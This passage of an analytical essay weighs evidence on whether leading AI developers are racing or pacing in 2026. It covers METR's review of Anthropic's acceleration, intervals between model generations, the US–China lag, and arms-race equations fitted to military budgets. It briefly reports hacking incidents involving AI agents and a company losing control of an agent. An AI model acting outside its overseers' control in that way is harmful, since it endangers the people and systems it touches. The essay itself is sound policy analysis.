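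METR gives reasons its figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and is not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

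### How long the steps are

Several published intervals that look like step lengths measure different things. The shortest is the time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

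The industry as a whole sets a new record every seven weeks, but this interval is neither the generation time nor any developer's decision period. Three developers that each released a record-setting model every 21 weeks, on staggered schedules, would produce the same interval, and so would a single developer that released one every seven weeks. However, the frequent changes of leader indicate that the leading companies are close together.

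The intervals between completed training runs come closer to the generation time. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express. These dates are about four to six weeks apart, but that interval could still understate the generation time. If each run takes three months and a new one starts every month, a model finishes every month. But a model that finishes in July can help design only later runs, the first of which finishes in October, so the generation time is three months. Feedback loops that need no new training may be much shorter.

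The published intervals between generations are compatible with a minimum of either one month or three. In the earlier calculation, that difference added almost a year to the time needed for a 500-fold gain. The data also cover far too few generations to show whether each interval is shorter than the last.

Epoch AI measures the lag between the United States and China by comparing the dates at which each country's models reached a given score on its index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The size of the capability gap depends on the pace of growth. If time horizons double every 196 days, a seven-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about twice as long as the follower's. If they double every 89 days, the same lead makes it more than five times as long.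 A test of compounding or copying would require data on whether the lag has been growing or shrinking, which an average over three years can't show.

Openly available models give a rough idea of how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That lag is an upper limit on the delay before others can match a leading model, since larger open models can be more capable. It can't be used as a measure of the copying rate c, because developers of open models also make their own discoveries.

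The last interval is the time between development and release, which is the lag L in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. The Anthropic model that finished training in July was still unreleased when METR completed its investigation at the end of October, so its lag was at least three months. In the worked example with a time unit of one year, firms could sustain pacing with a three-month lag at a hazard of 0.8 but not at 0.7. With a unit of ten years, they could sustain it at every hazard in the table. A delay is not necessarily a sign of secrecy, since a company may also hold a model back because it is unsafe or expensive to run.

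### Arms-race equations and military budgets

Knowing how quickly rivals can respond is of limited use without knowing how strongly they respond. Economists and political scientists have tried for decades to estimate the strength of military rivals' responses by fitting Richardson's equations to spending data. Richardson made the first attempt, using the budgets of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support for his equations, although he noted that other wars had no arms race before them.

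Smith explains that growing budgets are weak evidence that the two alliances were reacting to each other. Each might have been following its own plans, perhaps under pressure from its arms industry, or both might have been reacting to a third country. Later researchers therefore looked for a direct effect of one country's spending on the other's. Most surveys of this work, including one that Smith co-wrote in 2007, find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. The most promising case was India and Pakistan, whose spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted an action–reaction pattern better than most. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

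The results depend on choices the theory doesn't dictate, such as the exchange rate, whether to use spending or its share of national income, and which other influences to include. Last year's budget predicts this year's so well that little variation remains for the rival's spending to explain. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying specifications until one confirms what they already believed.

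Even perfect data can leave the reaction strength b undetermined. In an escalating race between identical rivals, a researcher can learn only b − a from the growth of total spending. The rate at which the difference in their spending shrinks would give a + b, but if both rivals always spend the same amount, there is no difference to observe. Growth of 0.3 a year fits a = 1 and b = 1.3, but it also fits two countries that ignore each other and expand at 0.3 a year for reasons of their own. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a shock that hits only one country.

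The treatment of time also affects the estimate. Suppose such a shock occurs, and annual budgets show total spending growing by 35 per cent a year while the gap between the rivals' spending shrinks by 90 per cent a year. A researcher who assumes continuous adjustment gets b = 1.3 and a = 1.0. One who assumes that each side makes a single decision a year gets b = 0.62 and a = 0.27 from the same figures. Both models fit the data perfectly and predict that spending will escalate, but their estimates of b, the strength of each side's reaction to the other, differ by a factor of two.

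Estimating b for AI developers would run into the same problems. Developers sell to the same customers, buy from the same chip makers and respond to the same technical advances, so their spending would rise together even if each ignored its rivals. Their spending record is also much shorter than the 35 years of Indian and Pakistani budgets.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers' conduct might be more informative than their spending, because the racing and pacing strategies differ in how much restraint they involve. Leading AI companies talked about restraint more in 2026 than the simplest racing models would suggest. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing.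 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. During the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

A developer's statements in support of pacing are weak evidence that it will slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm benefits when its rival slows down, whether or not the firm intends to do the same. A firm that planned to race would therefore have the same reason to praise pacing as one that planned to slow down.

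Developers give up more by pausing than by making a statement, so a pause is better evidence of a pacing strategy, but a developer may also pause to make repairs. Several hacking incidents involving AI agents preceded Amodei's call, and The Indian Express describes the call as a response to them. A company that has lost control of an AI agent has reason to stop and fix its safeguards even if it has no rivals. Such a pause should end when the repairs are finished, whereas one that is part of a pacing strategy should depend on how far safety has advanced and on what rivals are doing.

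Regulation is another possible motive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which suggests that they faced little immediate legal pressure to slow down. Companies may still have wanted to prevent stricter rules later. Critics of the September proposals instead suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead, in which case those companies could favour it for profit alone.

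Cost could also matter, because pausing a training run frees chips to serve paying customers, so the pause may be cheaper than it looks. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to appear careful to investors as well as regulators.

METR's assessment, the closest thing to an independent check, shows no slowdown at Anthropic. The company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and one of the three training runs ended in September or October, around or after Amodei's call. But the measurement covers a year, and only the last few weeks came after the call, so it would hardly reflect a change of policy in September.

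Fast progress is also compatible with the pacing strategy, which lets firms race while they are below the safety threshold or behind a rival. To tell pacing from racing, an observer would have to know where the threshold is, and nobody has measured it. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would at least have indicated how the company prioritizes them. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

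Of the developers' actions, the commitment to outside evaluators corresponds most closely to the theory, because it could shorten the lag before rivals learn that a firm has stopped pacing. METR's review, which began earlier and is separate from that commitment, illustrates some of the difficulties. The public learned in November about a model that had finished training in July. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it left rivals knowing that Anthropic was accelerating and with no way to confirm restraint. In a close race, that could encourage them to speed up too.

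Testing whether the race is dynamically stable would require several disturbances and a record of what each developer did afterwards, which this evidence does not provide. If one company paused and its rivals slowed down within a few weeks, then sped up again when it resumed, that would be evidence of conditional restraint. If its rivals kept going at the same speed and the company then resumed, that would look more like a return to racing.

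Anthropic's safety policy may provide a more informative case. It includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy. If the company slows down because it has crossed a threshold it set in advance, repair and cost are less likely to explain the slowdown than they are to explain a pause after an incident.
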